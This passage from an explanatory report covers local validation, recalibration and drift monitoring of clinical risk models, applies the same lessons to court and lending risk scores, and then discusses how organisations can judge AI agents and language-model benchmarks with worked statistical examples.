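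Little of the necessary data exists. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) examined 177 studies of medical models that combine several kinds of data, such as scans and laboratory results. None had tested its model prospectively, not even in a trial that hid the output from staff. For now, it makes sense to use external results to choose which model to try and local results to decide whether to use it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* adds that validation should match how widely people will use the model.

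### Run a silent trial

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live data but hides the output from the staff who would act on it. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second sepsis model this way. A trial can follow these steps:

1. Freeze the model and the analysis plan, as for an external validation.
2. Log every prediction with its time, its inputs and the software version.
3. In the first days, check that the data arrive on time and in the right units. Old records may include results that staff entered hours later, so a model can have less information in live use than it had in a test on those records.
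4. Count how many alerts each possible threshold would produce in a day.
5. Once the outcomes are known, measure discrimination, calibration and net benefit, using only predictions made early enough for staff to act.

The trial needs to run longer when the outcome is rarer. A hospital with 50 new patients a day would see 100 cases in about four weeks if 7.1% of patients have the outcome, but in three months if 2.2% do.

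A hospital can also use the log to run the same live data through a rival model without installing it, as in the German study, provided the log contains the inputs the rival needs. A silent trial cannot show whether staff would respond well to the alerts, because nobody sees them.

### Set a local threshold

The two frequencies in that example come from the data of Dam and colleagues, in which 7.1% of patients at a Rotterdam hospital returned to intensive care or died within a week, compared with 2.2% of heart-surgery patients in Amsterdam. Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% in both groups.

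| Per 1,000 patients | 7.1% have the outcome | 2.2% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 71 | 22 |
| Correct alerts | 43 | 13 |
| False alarms | 93 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 12% |

Staff in the second group would receive 111 alerts instead of 136, so their workload would be only slightly lower. But about one alert in eight would be correct, compared with nearly one in three in the first group.

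To reach 31% again while catching 60% of cases, the alert would need a specificity of about 97%, which would take a better model. With the existing model, the hospital can only adjust the threshold to suit its staffing. It should choose the threshold using its own data, because Epic's second model needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases at different health systems.

### Recalibrate or retrain

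If only the frequency of the outcome has changed, the same correction works for every patient. In the example, the odds of the outcome are 0.076 in the first group and 0.022 in the second. The hospital multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the second to the first, about 0.29, which is the same as subtracting 1.22 from the log odds. A predicted risk of 20% becomes about 7%. If staff act on risks of at least 10%, the alert now goes off only for patients whose original predicted risk was at least 27%.

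When the spread of the predictions is also wrong, the hospital can use

corrected log odds = a + b × original log odds,

where a and b are the calibration intercept and slope that best fit the silent trial. In the cardiovascular models tested by Gulati and colleagues, correcting both removed most of the calibration error. The order of the patients stays the same as long as b is positive, so recalibration does not improve the AUROC.

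The hospital should rule out data errors first, because recalibration may make the average risk look right while individual predictions remain wrong.

A single correction can also hide errors in particular groups. In Amsterdam, one of the imported models tested by Dam and colleagues predicted an average risk of 10.0%, but the true figure was 5.9%. Multiplying every prediction by 0.59 would correct the average, but the predictions could still be too high for some groups and too low for others.

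| | Predicted risk | Risk after correction | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-surgery patients | 8.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Other patients | 11.3% | 6.7% | 9.2% |

After the correction, the model would still overstate the risk for heart-surgery patients by more than a factor of two, and it would now understate the risk for everyone else. This hospital would need a separate correction for each group.

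If the model ranks patients poorly, the hospital needs to retrain it or choose another. In the study by de Hond and colleagues described earlier, retraining in Leiden raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79, about what the original model had scored in Amsterdam (0.78). The model, Pacmed Critical, was an earlier version of the kind that Dam and colleagues studied. Retraining on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 was enough, and adding patients from 2016 and 2017 made no difference.

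The improvement was large enough to matter for decisions. At a risk threshold of 10%, the final retrained model had a net benefit of 0.015, compared with about 0.010 for the original model, even after the original was recalibrated for Leiden. The difference is equivalent to five more correct alerts per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. Some of the gain may have come from inputs the Leiden team added, such as measures of how ill patients were. Pacmed, the company behind the model, funded two of the researchers.

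Youssef and colleagues say that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model. This is plausible for recalibration, which estimates only one or two numbers. Retraining takes far more data. Dam and colleagues calculated that a model with 52 inputs needed between 7,300 and 8,800 patients. A hospital with fewer patients could recalibrate an imported model or build a simpler one, and then test the result on later patients.

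### Release the model and keep checking it

The hospital can release the model on one or two wards first to find practical problems before they affect everyone. After that, it has to watch for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, treatments and records change.

The drift can become large, as it did with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011.

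| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted deaths | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed divided by predicted | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Predicted death rates rose partly because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. By the end, a hospital with a death rate of 5.6%, twice the average, could still have appeared to do better than predicted.

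The AUROC did not reveal the problem, as it varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. The same thing happened with models of kidney injury at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Researchers built these models from patients admitted in 2003 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the frequency of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. This happened with logistic regression and with the more complex random forests and neural networks.

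Drift does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals over several years, including the first two years of the pandemic. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. Neither the AUROCs nor the net benefit at the thresholds of interest changed significantly, and alerts did not surge as they did at Michigan. The study came from the same company-linked group as the German live test, and the lack of a significant change does not prove that nothing changed.

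A hospital should therefore track calibration and net benefit as well as AUROC. How often it can do so usefully depends on the number of cases. With 50 patients a day and an outcome frequency of 2.2%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an observed-to-expected ratio that varies by chance within these ranges 95% of the time:

| Period | Expected cases | Range of ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 33 | 0.71 to 1.40 |
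| Three months | 99 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| One year | 396 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

A monthly calibration check would often miss a 20% error in the average risk. Over a year, there is also a 46% chance that at least one check would raise a false alarm because its result fell outside the range by luck. It is better to check calibration every three months or every year, and to check missing data and the number of alerts every week, because faults in these can appear suddenly.

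The hospital should compare each result with the original silent trial as well as with the previous year's result. EuroSCORE's observed-to-expected ratio fell by an average of about 7% a year, which is small enough that a single hospital could mistake each year's drop for chance. The hospital should also repeat the silent trial after any major change to the model or the records system.

Staff feedback is useful but cannot replace data on outcomes. In Stuttgart, staff commented on 134 kidney-injury alerts. They found 34% useful, already knew about the risk in 38%, and considered 28% false. But of 20 patients with supposedly false alerts who had since gone home, four had a kidney injury among their final diagnoses.

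### When an alert prevents the outcomes it predicts

*From bedside to bench* calls for repeated validation as patients and care change, but warns that validation after release has its own problems. For example, a useful alert changes the outcomes that researchers need to use to judge it.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without alerts, 30% of the flagged patients and 2% of the others would have a serious complication. When staff see the alerts, they give the flagged patients a treatment that halves their risk.

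| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Complications in 100 flagged patients | 30 | 15 |
| Complications in 900 other patients | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 45% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The alert has prevented 15 complications, yet every measure of the model has got worse. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will learn that these patients have a risk of only 15%. With a threshold of 20%, the alert would stop going off for them, staff would stop treating them, and their risk would return to 30%.

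The most direct remedy is to withhold the alert for a small random share of patients. Their outcomes show what happens without the alert, so the hospital can use them to evaluate and retrain the model. In this example, the hospital would need to withhold the alert for about 2,100 patients to observe 100 complications. This is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the alert helps. Waiting may also make the results less informative, because staff may by then have learned from the alerts to recognise similar patients unaided.

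The hospital can also introduce the alert on different wards in random order and compare complications on wards with and without it. This measures the benefit to patients, which matters more than the AUROC. If the hospital cannot randomise, it can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. Both groups have almost the same risk, so a sudden drop in complications at the threshold suggests that the alert works. This method requires many patients and gives little evidence of the alert's effect on patients with much higher scores.

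Researchers can also use records of who received treatment to try to estimate what each patient's risk would have been without it. The estimate is reliable only if the records include the main reasons doctors treated some patients and not others, and it is often doubtful that they do.

A simpler check is to look at patients below the threshold. The alert does not affect their care directly, so if their complications also fall well below the predicted number, something else has probably changed. In the example, their complication rate stays at 2%, which suggests that the alert caused the fall among flagged patients.

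### The FDA's position on monitoring

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has not yet finalised its main guidance on managing AI devices after release. It published a draft in January 2025. On October 1, 2026, it made the final version a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, up from the second tier on an earlier list (Taylor, 2026: *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA guidance is not legally binding even when final.

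According to MedTech Dive, the draft covers monitoring in real-world use. The outlet also quotes Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, as saying that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in those patients. This is close to the targeted validation described earlier, but it does not mean testing at every hospital. De Hond and colleagues cite an older analysis in which fewer than a third of FDA-approved models had a reported test at more than one site.

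The rules for updating a model are more developed. In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a company applying for authorisation describes future updates and how it will test them. The company does not need a further application for a change that follows the plan, if the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must make the changes exactly as planned. A company could in principle use such a plan for regular recalibration or retraining.

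The FDA is still working out how to monitor the performance of AI devices. It has asked for public comments on which measures, methods and data sources to use, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI. On December 3, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

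Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that in November ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices. Hospitals therefore cannot yet rely on a national system to detect a failing model. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

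## Applying these practices to risk scores in courts and lending

Courts and banks also use formulas to predict what one person will do. A judge deciding on bail may see a score estimating the chance that the defendant will miss the trial or commit another crime, and a bank may use the estimated chance of default to decide whether to grant a loan. Many of these scores come from regression equations much like clinical ones, and researchers test them with the same measures. But nobody learns how people who were refused bail or a loan would have behaved, and police records show only some crimes. Hospitals have milder versions of both problems.

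### Studies by a tool's own designers

Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, tested whether the designers of a violence risk tool report better results for it than other researchers do. They searched for studies of nine widely used tools from 1966 to 2011 and obtained data on 30,165 people in 104 samples. For about two thirds of the samples, they got the figures directly from the researchers who ran the studies.

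The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool gives a moderate or high rating to someone who later offends, divided by the same odds for someone who does not. Guessing gives a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent studies (2.45 to 3.88). If a tool gives a low rating to 60% of the people who do not offend, these ratios mean it gives a moderate or high rating to 81% of those who do in a designer's study, but 67% in an independent one.

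The evidence is weaker than these two ratios suggest. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. When Singh and colleagues counted only a high rating as a prediction of offending, they found no clear difference (P = 0.31), though with so few designers' samples they could have missed one. Differences in the samples' type of offence, ethnic make-up and average age do not seem to explain the main result, because the estimated effect was no smaller after the researchers allowed for them, though it was less certain (P = 0.08).

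Designers may train their raters better and follow the manual more closely, or they may leave poor results unpublished. Either way, a prison that buys the tool should expect results closer to the independent figure, unless it can match the designers' training. Readers often could not tell whether a study was independent. In 25 of the 83 studies, an author had designed or translated the tool, and none of the 25 disclosed this, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures.

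Researchers had already argued about this "allegiance effect". Singh and colleagues describe a 2008 analysis by Blair and others of three tools, in which the average correlation between score and outcome was 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in independent ones. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped design two of the tools, replied in 2010 with an analysis that added unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples and found similar AUROCs in both groups. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools also found no effect. Singh and colleagues object that neither analysis formally tested the difference. Both also came from tool designers or a student they supervised, so they are not ideal evidence against this kind of bias. No later meta-analysis appears to have settled the question.

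### One tool in several countries

Seena Fazel, who co-wrote the 2013 analysis, later helped develop OxRec, which predicts whether someone leaving prison will commit a violent offence within one or two years. It uses 14 facts, such as age, previous violent crime and drug use. Its developers built it from Swedish national registers.

Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tested the OxRec tool on 9,072 Dutch prisoners. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested it on 1,770 people who left prison for the Thames Valley area in 2017–2018. They had to adapt several inputs. They used warnings from police and custody staff in place of diagnoses of mental disorder, and they assigned everyone the Swedish average for education and income because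 the records lacked both.

| | Violent reoffending within two years | AUROC | Original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 21% | 0.76 | |
| Netherlands | 16% | 0.68 | Too high |
| England | 43% | 0.71 | Too low |

The AUROC fell by 0.08 in the Netherlands and 0.05 in England, about as much as a typical clinical model's does at a new hospital. *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country* reports a similar drop in Tajikistan, from 0.74 to 0.70 for offences within a year.

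Calibration was a bigger problem. In England, the study's overall ratio of actual to predicted violent reoffending was about 1.7, but Beaudry and colleagues describe the actual risk as two to three times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to a change in how reoffending was defined. Only convictions counted in Sweden, while a police suspicion was enough in England. Official reoffending statistics are similar in the two countries. Recalibration corrected the average, but this was guaranteed because the researchers fitted the correction to the same 1,770 people. They did not test the corrected version on people released later.

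OxRec's developers took part in both the English and the Dutch tests, so the authorship effect may apply here too. Fazel and colleagues also compare OxRec favourably with older tools, which had AUROCs of around 0.70 in mostly small research studies. But when researchers tested two of those older tools in ordinary use in Belgium, the AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.55.

The Dutch probation service adopted OxRec in 2018. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), which found three faults in the service's software. One was that formulas had been swapped, according to the inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026). Because of the three faults, the tool had never made a correct prediction there. The inspectorate estimated from simulations that the correct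 formula would have put about 21% of people in a different risk category, usually a higher one. It did not examine how far the errors changed the advice that courts received. The probation service later paused its use of the tool.

None of this contradicts the Dutch validation, because the researchers had tested the formula and the probation service was running something else. An earlier article by supporters of the tool, *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, called OxRec the most transparently reported risk tool they knew of. Anyone could therefore have calculated twenty scores by hand from the published formula and compared them with the software's output, but apparently nobody did so for seven years. The inspectorate also found that the service used two other tools, for men convicted of sexual offences, that no one had validated in a Dutch population.

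### What US bank supervisors ask for

Banks have had formal guidance on checking their models for longer than hospitals have. On April 17, 2026, US bank supervisors (the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC) replaced the 2011 version and withdrew 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the 2011 version, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

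The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank cannot wait, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. Validation has three parts. First, reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Second, they compare its predictions with what happened, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it if the errors stay outside the bank's limits. Third, after release, the bank keeps checking whether changes in its products, clients or markets have made the model less accurate.

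The central idea is "effective challenge", criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The 2011 version, which survives in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), stressed keeping reviewers separate from developers so that reviewers have a stronger incentive to find faults. Under the 2026 version, reviewers should still be independent, but the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its staff. This gives small teams more freedom, but also makes it easier for a bank to let a developer's close colleague do the review.

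The guidance is now explicitly voluntary. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, but it still covers ordinary credit scores, as the OCC (2026) confirmed in a November framework for its examiners.

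Medicine could adopt several of these practices. Under the banking guidance, a reviewer with the authority to delay the launch would normally have tested Epic's first sepsis model before a hospital used it. The guidance also says that banks should compare the predictions of models they buy with outcomes themselves, even when the model's code is secret.

A model inventory would help too. The guidance warns that several models can fail together if they rely on the same data. A hospital that replaces its laboratory system could damage its sepsis, kidney and readmission scores on the same day, and a list of each model's inputs would show staff which models to retest. The 2011 version also warns about relying on users to report problems, because they seldom question results that suit them. Nurses, for example, will complain about false alarms but may never notice a missing alert.

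These principles come from supervisors' experience and industry comments, not experiments, so they are weaker evidence than the clinical studies. Banks also have a motive that hospitals may lack, since a bank with a bad credit model loses its own money.

### When decisions hide the outcomes

If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects lending. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a lender sees repayment or default only if it approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms. A hospital, by contrast, usually knows whether a patient died there, whatever the doctors decided.

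An invented example shows how a poor model can pass its test. Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court. A model that uses only age and criminal record gives half a 10% risk of committing a crime before trial and the other half a 30% risk. The judges, who also see the charge, detain everyone accused of violating a domestic-violence protective order, and 70% of those people would commit a crime if released. The detention rule is realistic. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) reports that such a charge can make a defendant ineligible for release in New Hampshire.

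| Defendants | Would offend, score of 10% | Would offend, score of 30% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 30 of 300 (10%) | 135 of 450 (30%) | 0.64 |
| Detained | 140 of 200 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 0.50 |
| All | 170 of 500 (34%) | 170 of 500 (34%) | 0.50 |

An evaluator can see only the first row, where the model is perfectly calibrated and ranks people better than chance. Among all defendants, the score is useless because both groups have the same risk. If the court began releasing everyone with a score of 10%, it would expect 50 of them to offend, but 170 would. External validation at another court with the same detention rule would give the same reassuring result.

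Testing the score on released defendants is misleading only if the court will also use it to decide about people like those whom judges used to detain. If judges keep detaining people on the basis of the charge and consult the score only for everyone else, the released defendants are the right population and the test is sound.

Let X stand for what the model knows, Y = 1 for a new crime, and D for the judge's decision, with D = 1 for release and D = 0 for detention. The risk for everyone with the same X is

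P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | X, D=1) · P(D=1 | X) + P(Y=1 | X, D=0) · P(D=0 | X).

The records supply every term except P(Y=1 | X, D=0), the risk among detained people. That risk must lie between 0 and 1, so the evaluator can calculate a range for the overall risk. Judges released 60% of the defendants with a score of 10%, so the overall risk for this group is between 0.6 × 10% = 6% and 6% + 40% = 46%. They released 90% of those with a score of 30%, so the overall risk for that group is between 27% and 37%. The ranges overlap, so the evaluator cannot tell from these data which group is more dangerous. Data on more defendants would not narrow either range, because its width equals the share of people whom judges detained.

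Lenders sometimes avoid the problem by treating the people they approved as if they were all the applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the "known good-bad" approach and warns that it can be highly misleading. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks, whose error figures cover only people with a recorded outcome.

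Reweighting helps to compare hospitals but is less useful here. Most reweighting methods assume that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but in the example the model's data lack the charge. Adding the charge would not be enough, because judges released nobody with that charge, so there would be no one to give extra weight to.

A lender can learn whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a small random share of them and accepting some losses. A court cannot decently release dangerous people at random, but it can assign cases to judges at random. If one judge releases 60% of defendants and another releases 80%, the second judge's cases give some information about people whom the first would have detained. This method still leaves out anyone whom no judge would release.

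### When the record of the outcome is wrong

Police never hear of many crimes, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. If these errors were spread evenly, they would mostly make predictions less precise. But the errors can depend on the same facts that a model uses.

Suppose 30% of the people released into each of two districts commit a crime. Police record two thirds of these crimes in district A but only one third in district B, so the recorded rates are 20% and 10%. A model that knows only the district and predicts these rates would be perfectly calibrated to the records, with an AUROC of 0.60 if the districts are equally large. Measured against actual crimes, its AUROC would be 0.50, which is no better than chance. The model's scores reflect differences in policing, so it would pass validation against the records of any city with a similar pattern of policing. Recalibrating it to local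 arrests would not remove the error, because the arrests reflect the same differences.

The English OxRec study shows how much the choice of record can matter, but researchers seldom check its effect. They compared the official outcome with another source, such as people's own reports, in only three of the 104 samples that Singh and colleagues collected.

*COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software that estimates how often recorded outcomes are wrong and adjusts accuracy measures accordingly. The paper uses the VPRAI, a pretrial tool, as its example, but the comparison still covers only released defendants. The adjustment also depends on assumptions about how the errors arise, so it is best to report results with and without it. Lenders have less of this problem because their own accounts record missed payments.

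### Which practices carry over

Several clinical practices apply to courts and lending without change. Evaluators can freeze the model and the analysis plan, test the model in several jurisdictions and publish the results for each. They can also ask the same questions about a developer's figures, especially who ran the test. Local recalibration works as it does in a hospital, provided the outcome is well measured. The Dutch case is a strong reason to run the live software on known cases before anyone relies on it.

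Because a risk score's accuracy can depend on how the outcome is defined, a court should ask for separate results for suspicions, charges and convictions, much as a hospital might ask for results under several definitions of sepsis. Every evaluation should also state how many people had no observable outcome and give the range of risks that is possible without that information. A lender can eventually narrow that range considerably by approving some applicants at random and recording whether they repay.

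Thresholds need rethinking because a false positive can deprive someone of their freedom. At a threshold of 40%, OxRec flagged 77% of the English prisoners who reoffended within two years, but also 46% of those who did not. At this threshold, the net-benefit formula counts the harm of three false positives as equal to the benefit of two true positives. That weighting may be reasonable if flagged prisoners are offered addiction treatment, but few people would accept it for decisions to keep someone in prison. Beaudry and colleagues defend false positives only where the consequences are harmless.

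Courts can still run randomised trials by showing the score to some judges or probation officers and hiding it from others. This would measure whether the score improves decisions, but not what detained people would have done if released. Such trials are rare. In 2019, Fazel and colleagues knew of only one trial of structured violence risk assessment, which involved psychiatric outpatients. In that trial, violent crime was worse where staff had added a structured tool to their usual assessments.

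The law may also forbid an input that predicts well. The Dutch inspectorate objected to OxRec's use of income and neighbourhood, which could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. It cited the national human rights institute's view that such inputs are illegal without extra safeguards. If a court removes these inputs, it has a new model and must validate it again.

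## Applying these practices to general-purpose AI

A sepsis alert or a court's risk score produces one number for one purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can answer questions on almost any subject. Developers can also turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, and letting it carry out a task in many steps.

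An organisation that adopts a chatbot or an agent is in much the same position as a hospital that buys a sepsis model, because it has a score that someone else measured on other people's tasks. The size of the performance drops in hospitals is of little use to it, since a fall of 0.05 in AUROC has no equivalent for an agent that writes software. The methods for measuring those drops are more useful, but their clinical terms first need counterparts in general-purpose AI.

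### Counterparts for the clinical terms

| Clinical term | Counterpart for a language model or agent |
|---|---|
| Hospital | An organisation that uses the model, or a language, a family of tasks or a set of tools |
| Patient | One task or conversation |
| Case mix | The mix of easy and hard tasks |
| Recorded outcome | A verified result, such as code that passes hidden tests |
| Predicted risk | A score for how likely the work is to be correct |
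| Alert threshold | The rule for acting on that score |
| Unchanged model | The same model version, instructions, tools and settings |
| Silent trial | Running the model on real tasks without using the results |

A task can belong to several groups at once, whereas a patient is usually in one hospital at a time. A refund request at a Brazilian airline, for example, involves an organisation, a language, a type of task and a set of booking tools. Evaluators should group results by whatever is about to change. A company planning to open an office in São Paulo needs results by language, while one replacing its booking software needs results by tool.

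An agent's work has no decision threshold until someone sets a rule for acting on it. Suppose that accepting correct work without review saves ten minutes, and that an unnoticed error loses 90. Skipping the review saves time on average only if the work has a more than 90% chance of being correct. The rule also depends on calibration. If only 80% of the work that the agent scores at 95% is correct, the organisation loses an average of ten minutes per task by accepting it without review.

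### One agent at five organisations

Suppose five organisations test the same agent on many of their own tasks and find success rates of 82%, 74%, 69%, 85% and 50%. The mean is 72%. A sixth organisation can calculate a simple prediction interval from the five results.

1. The results differ from the mean by 10, 2, −3, 13 and −22 percentage points, and the squares of these differences add up to 766.
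2. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 191.5, so the standard deviation is 13.8 points.
3. The mean is itself uncertain, which raises the standard deviation for a new organisation to 13.8 × √(1 + 1/5), or 15.2.
4. With four degrees of freedom, t is 2.78, and 2.78 × 15.2 = 42.
5. The interval is 72 ± 42, which runs from 30% to the ceiling of 100%.

The random-effects formula given earlier, which uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, would put the lower end at about 24%. On the logit scale, the simple interval runs from 26% to 96%. With any of these methods, the sixth organisation learns very little about its own chances from an average of 72%.

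A vendor could make the record look much better by leaving out the fifth organisation. The mean would rise to 77.5% and the lower end of the simple interval would rise to 51%, just above the omitted result.

The fifth organisation's 50% completion rate may only reflect its mix of tasks. An agent that completes 90% of routine tasks and 40% of unusual ones at every organisation would score 50% where only one task in five is routine. The fifth organisation should first check that the agent had the right files and permissions, then compare its tasks with those of the other organisations.

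The sixth organisation gets a much better estimate from a local test. If it runs 200 of its own tasks and about 72% succeed, the margin of error is about six points either way.

### Whether broad training prevents losses

Language models train on text from many organisations, so a new organisation may be more familiar to them than a new hospital is to a model trained at a single hospital. The 4C Mortality Score, which was developed on data from 260 hospitals, gives this argument some support.

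Health-record foundation models are the clinical models most similar to language models. They learn general patterns from the coded events in patients' records, and researchers then adapt them to predict many outcomes. These models still perform worse when moved to a new hospital. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, moved one from Boston to Chicago. Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, combined patient records with a language model and moved the resulting model from Boston to Stanford without retraining. The table gives the AUROCs.

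| Outcome | Burkhart: Boston | Burkhart: Chicago | Shin and Kim: Boston | Shin and Kim: Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.867 | 0.758 |
| Readmission within 30 days | | | 0.798 | 0.640 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | | |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | | |

Predictions of death held up in both studies, while the other AUROCs fell by 0.11 to 0.27. Burkhart and colleagues suggest this is because death is a distinct, well-documented event, whereas admission to intensive care depends on local policies and free beds. Their comparison also mixes the effect of a new hospital with the effect of time, because the Boston records end in 2019 and the Chicago records come from the pandemic. Calibration also worsened. A version of Shin and Kim's model that writes out its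 reasoning gave Stanford patients an average 57% chance of a long stay, but only 31% had one.

Training on local data recovered much of the performance lost in Chicago for predicting admission to intensive care. After the researchers trained the whole model for this task on Boston data, its AUROC in Chicago was 0.615. Further training on 5% of the Chicago patients raised it to 0.766. The same step lowered the AUROC for predicting deaths from 0.914 to 0.892, perhaps because the patients in that 5% all came from the first five weeks of the pandemic.

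*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) reported better results. The researchers applied a model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients to data from a children's hospital in Toronto and to the Boston data, training only a simple final step on local patients. Across eight outcomes, the average AUROC was 0.880 in Toronto and 0.828 in Boston, compared with 0.855 and 0.807 for conventional models trained entirely on local data, though these differences could be due to chance. When the researchers also continued the general training on local records, the averages rose to 0.901 and 0.848, clearly better than the conventional models.

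Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*. They tested a Stanford model at Columbia University's hospital in New York, also with a locally trained final step, and it did worse than both the same type of model trained at Columbia and a conventional local model. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), a model from New York University made useful predictions at Stanford with no local training, but the best locally trained model did better for every condition.

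The amount of local data may explain part of the disagreement. Columbia has records of millions of patients, so an imported model was up against stronger local models there than in Toronto. Recording habits also differed, with Columbia averaging 118 distinct events per patient per year and Stanford averaging 29. But Jeanselme and colleagues moved only one model to one hospital. In the perspective article *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) blames such losses on the standard way of building these models, but this explanation seems too strong given the results in Toronto.

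Most of these models cover many tasks but were trained on data from a single health system, so their performance drops may overstate how much a language model's performance would drop. However, broad training helps only with what the training data contain, and they usually don't include a company's product codes, approval rules or internal tools. Developers also seldom release their training data, so the company cannot fit a membership model to find out how unfamiliar its tasks are and has to measure performance directly.

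### What benchmark scores measure

Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability or behaviour it is supposed to measure. A hospital that predicts deaths can largely assume construct validity, but a developer who reports a score for "reasoning" or "safety" has to provide evidence for it.

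In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% relied at least partly on material that was easy to get, much as intensive-care researchers rely on MIMIC. For example, no-calculator mathematics exams use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one does not predict how it handles larger numbers.

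Benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things.

Rankings from safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. The capability groups barely differed, since a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark. General ability may raise all the capability scores together, much as the better image classifiers stayed ahead on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

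BBQ is a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, but it seems to measure reasoning more than bias. Models' accuracy on it correlated more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore improve its bias score by making its model better at reasoning, without making it less biased.

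Bias benchmarks may agree only weakly even if each is sound, because "bias" can cover several separate problems, just as different definitions of sepsis pick out different patients. A buyer who cares about one of those problems should rely on a test of that problem rather than a general safety score.

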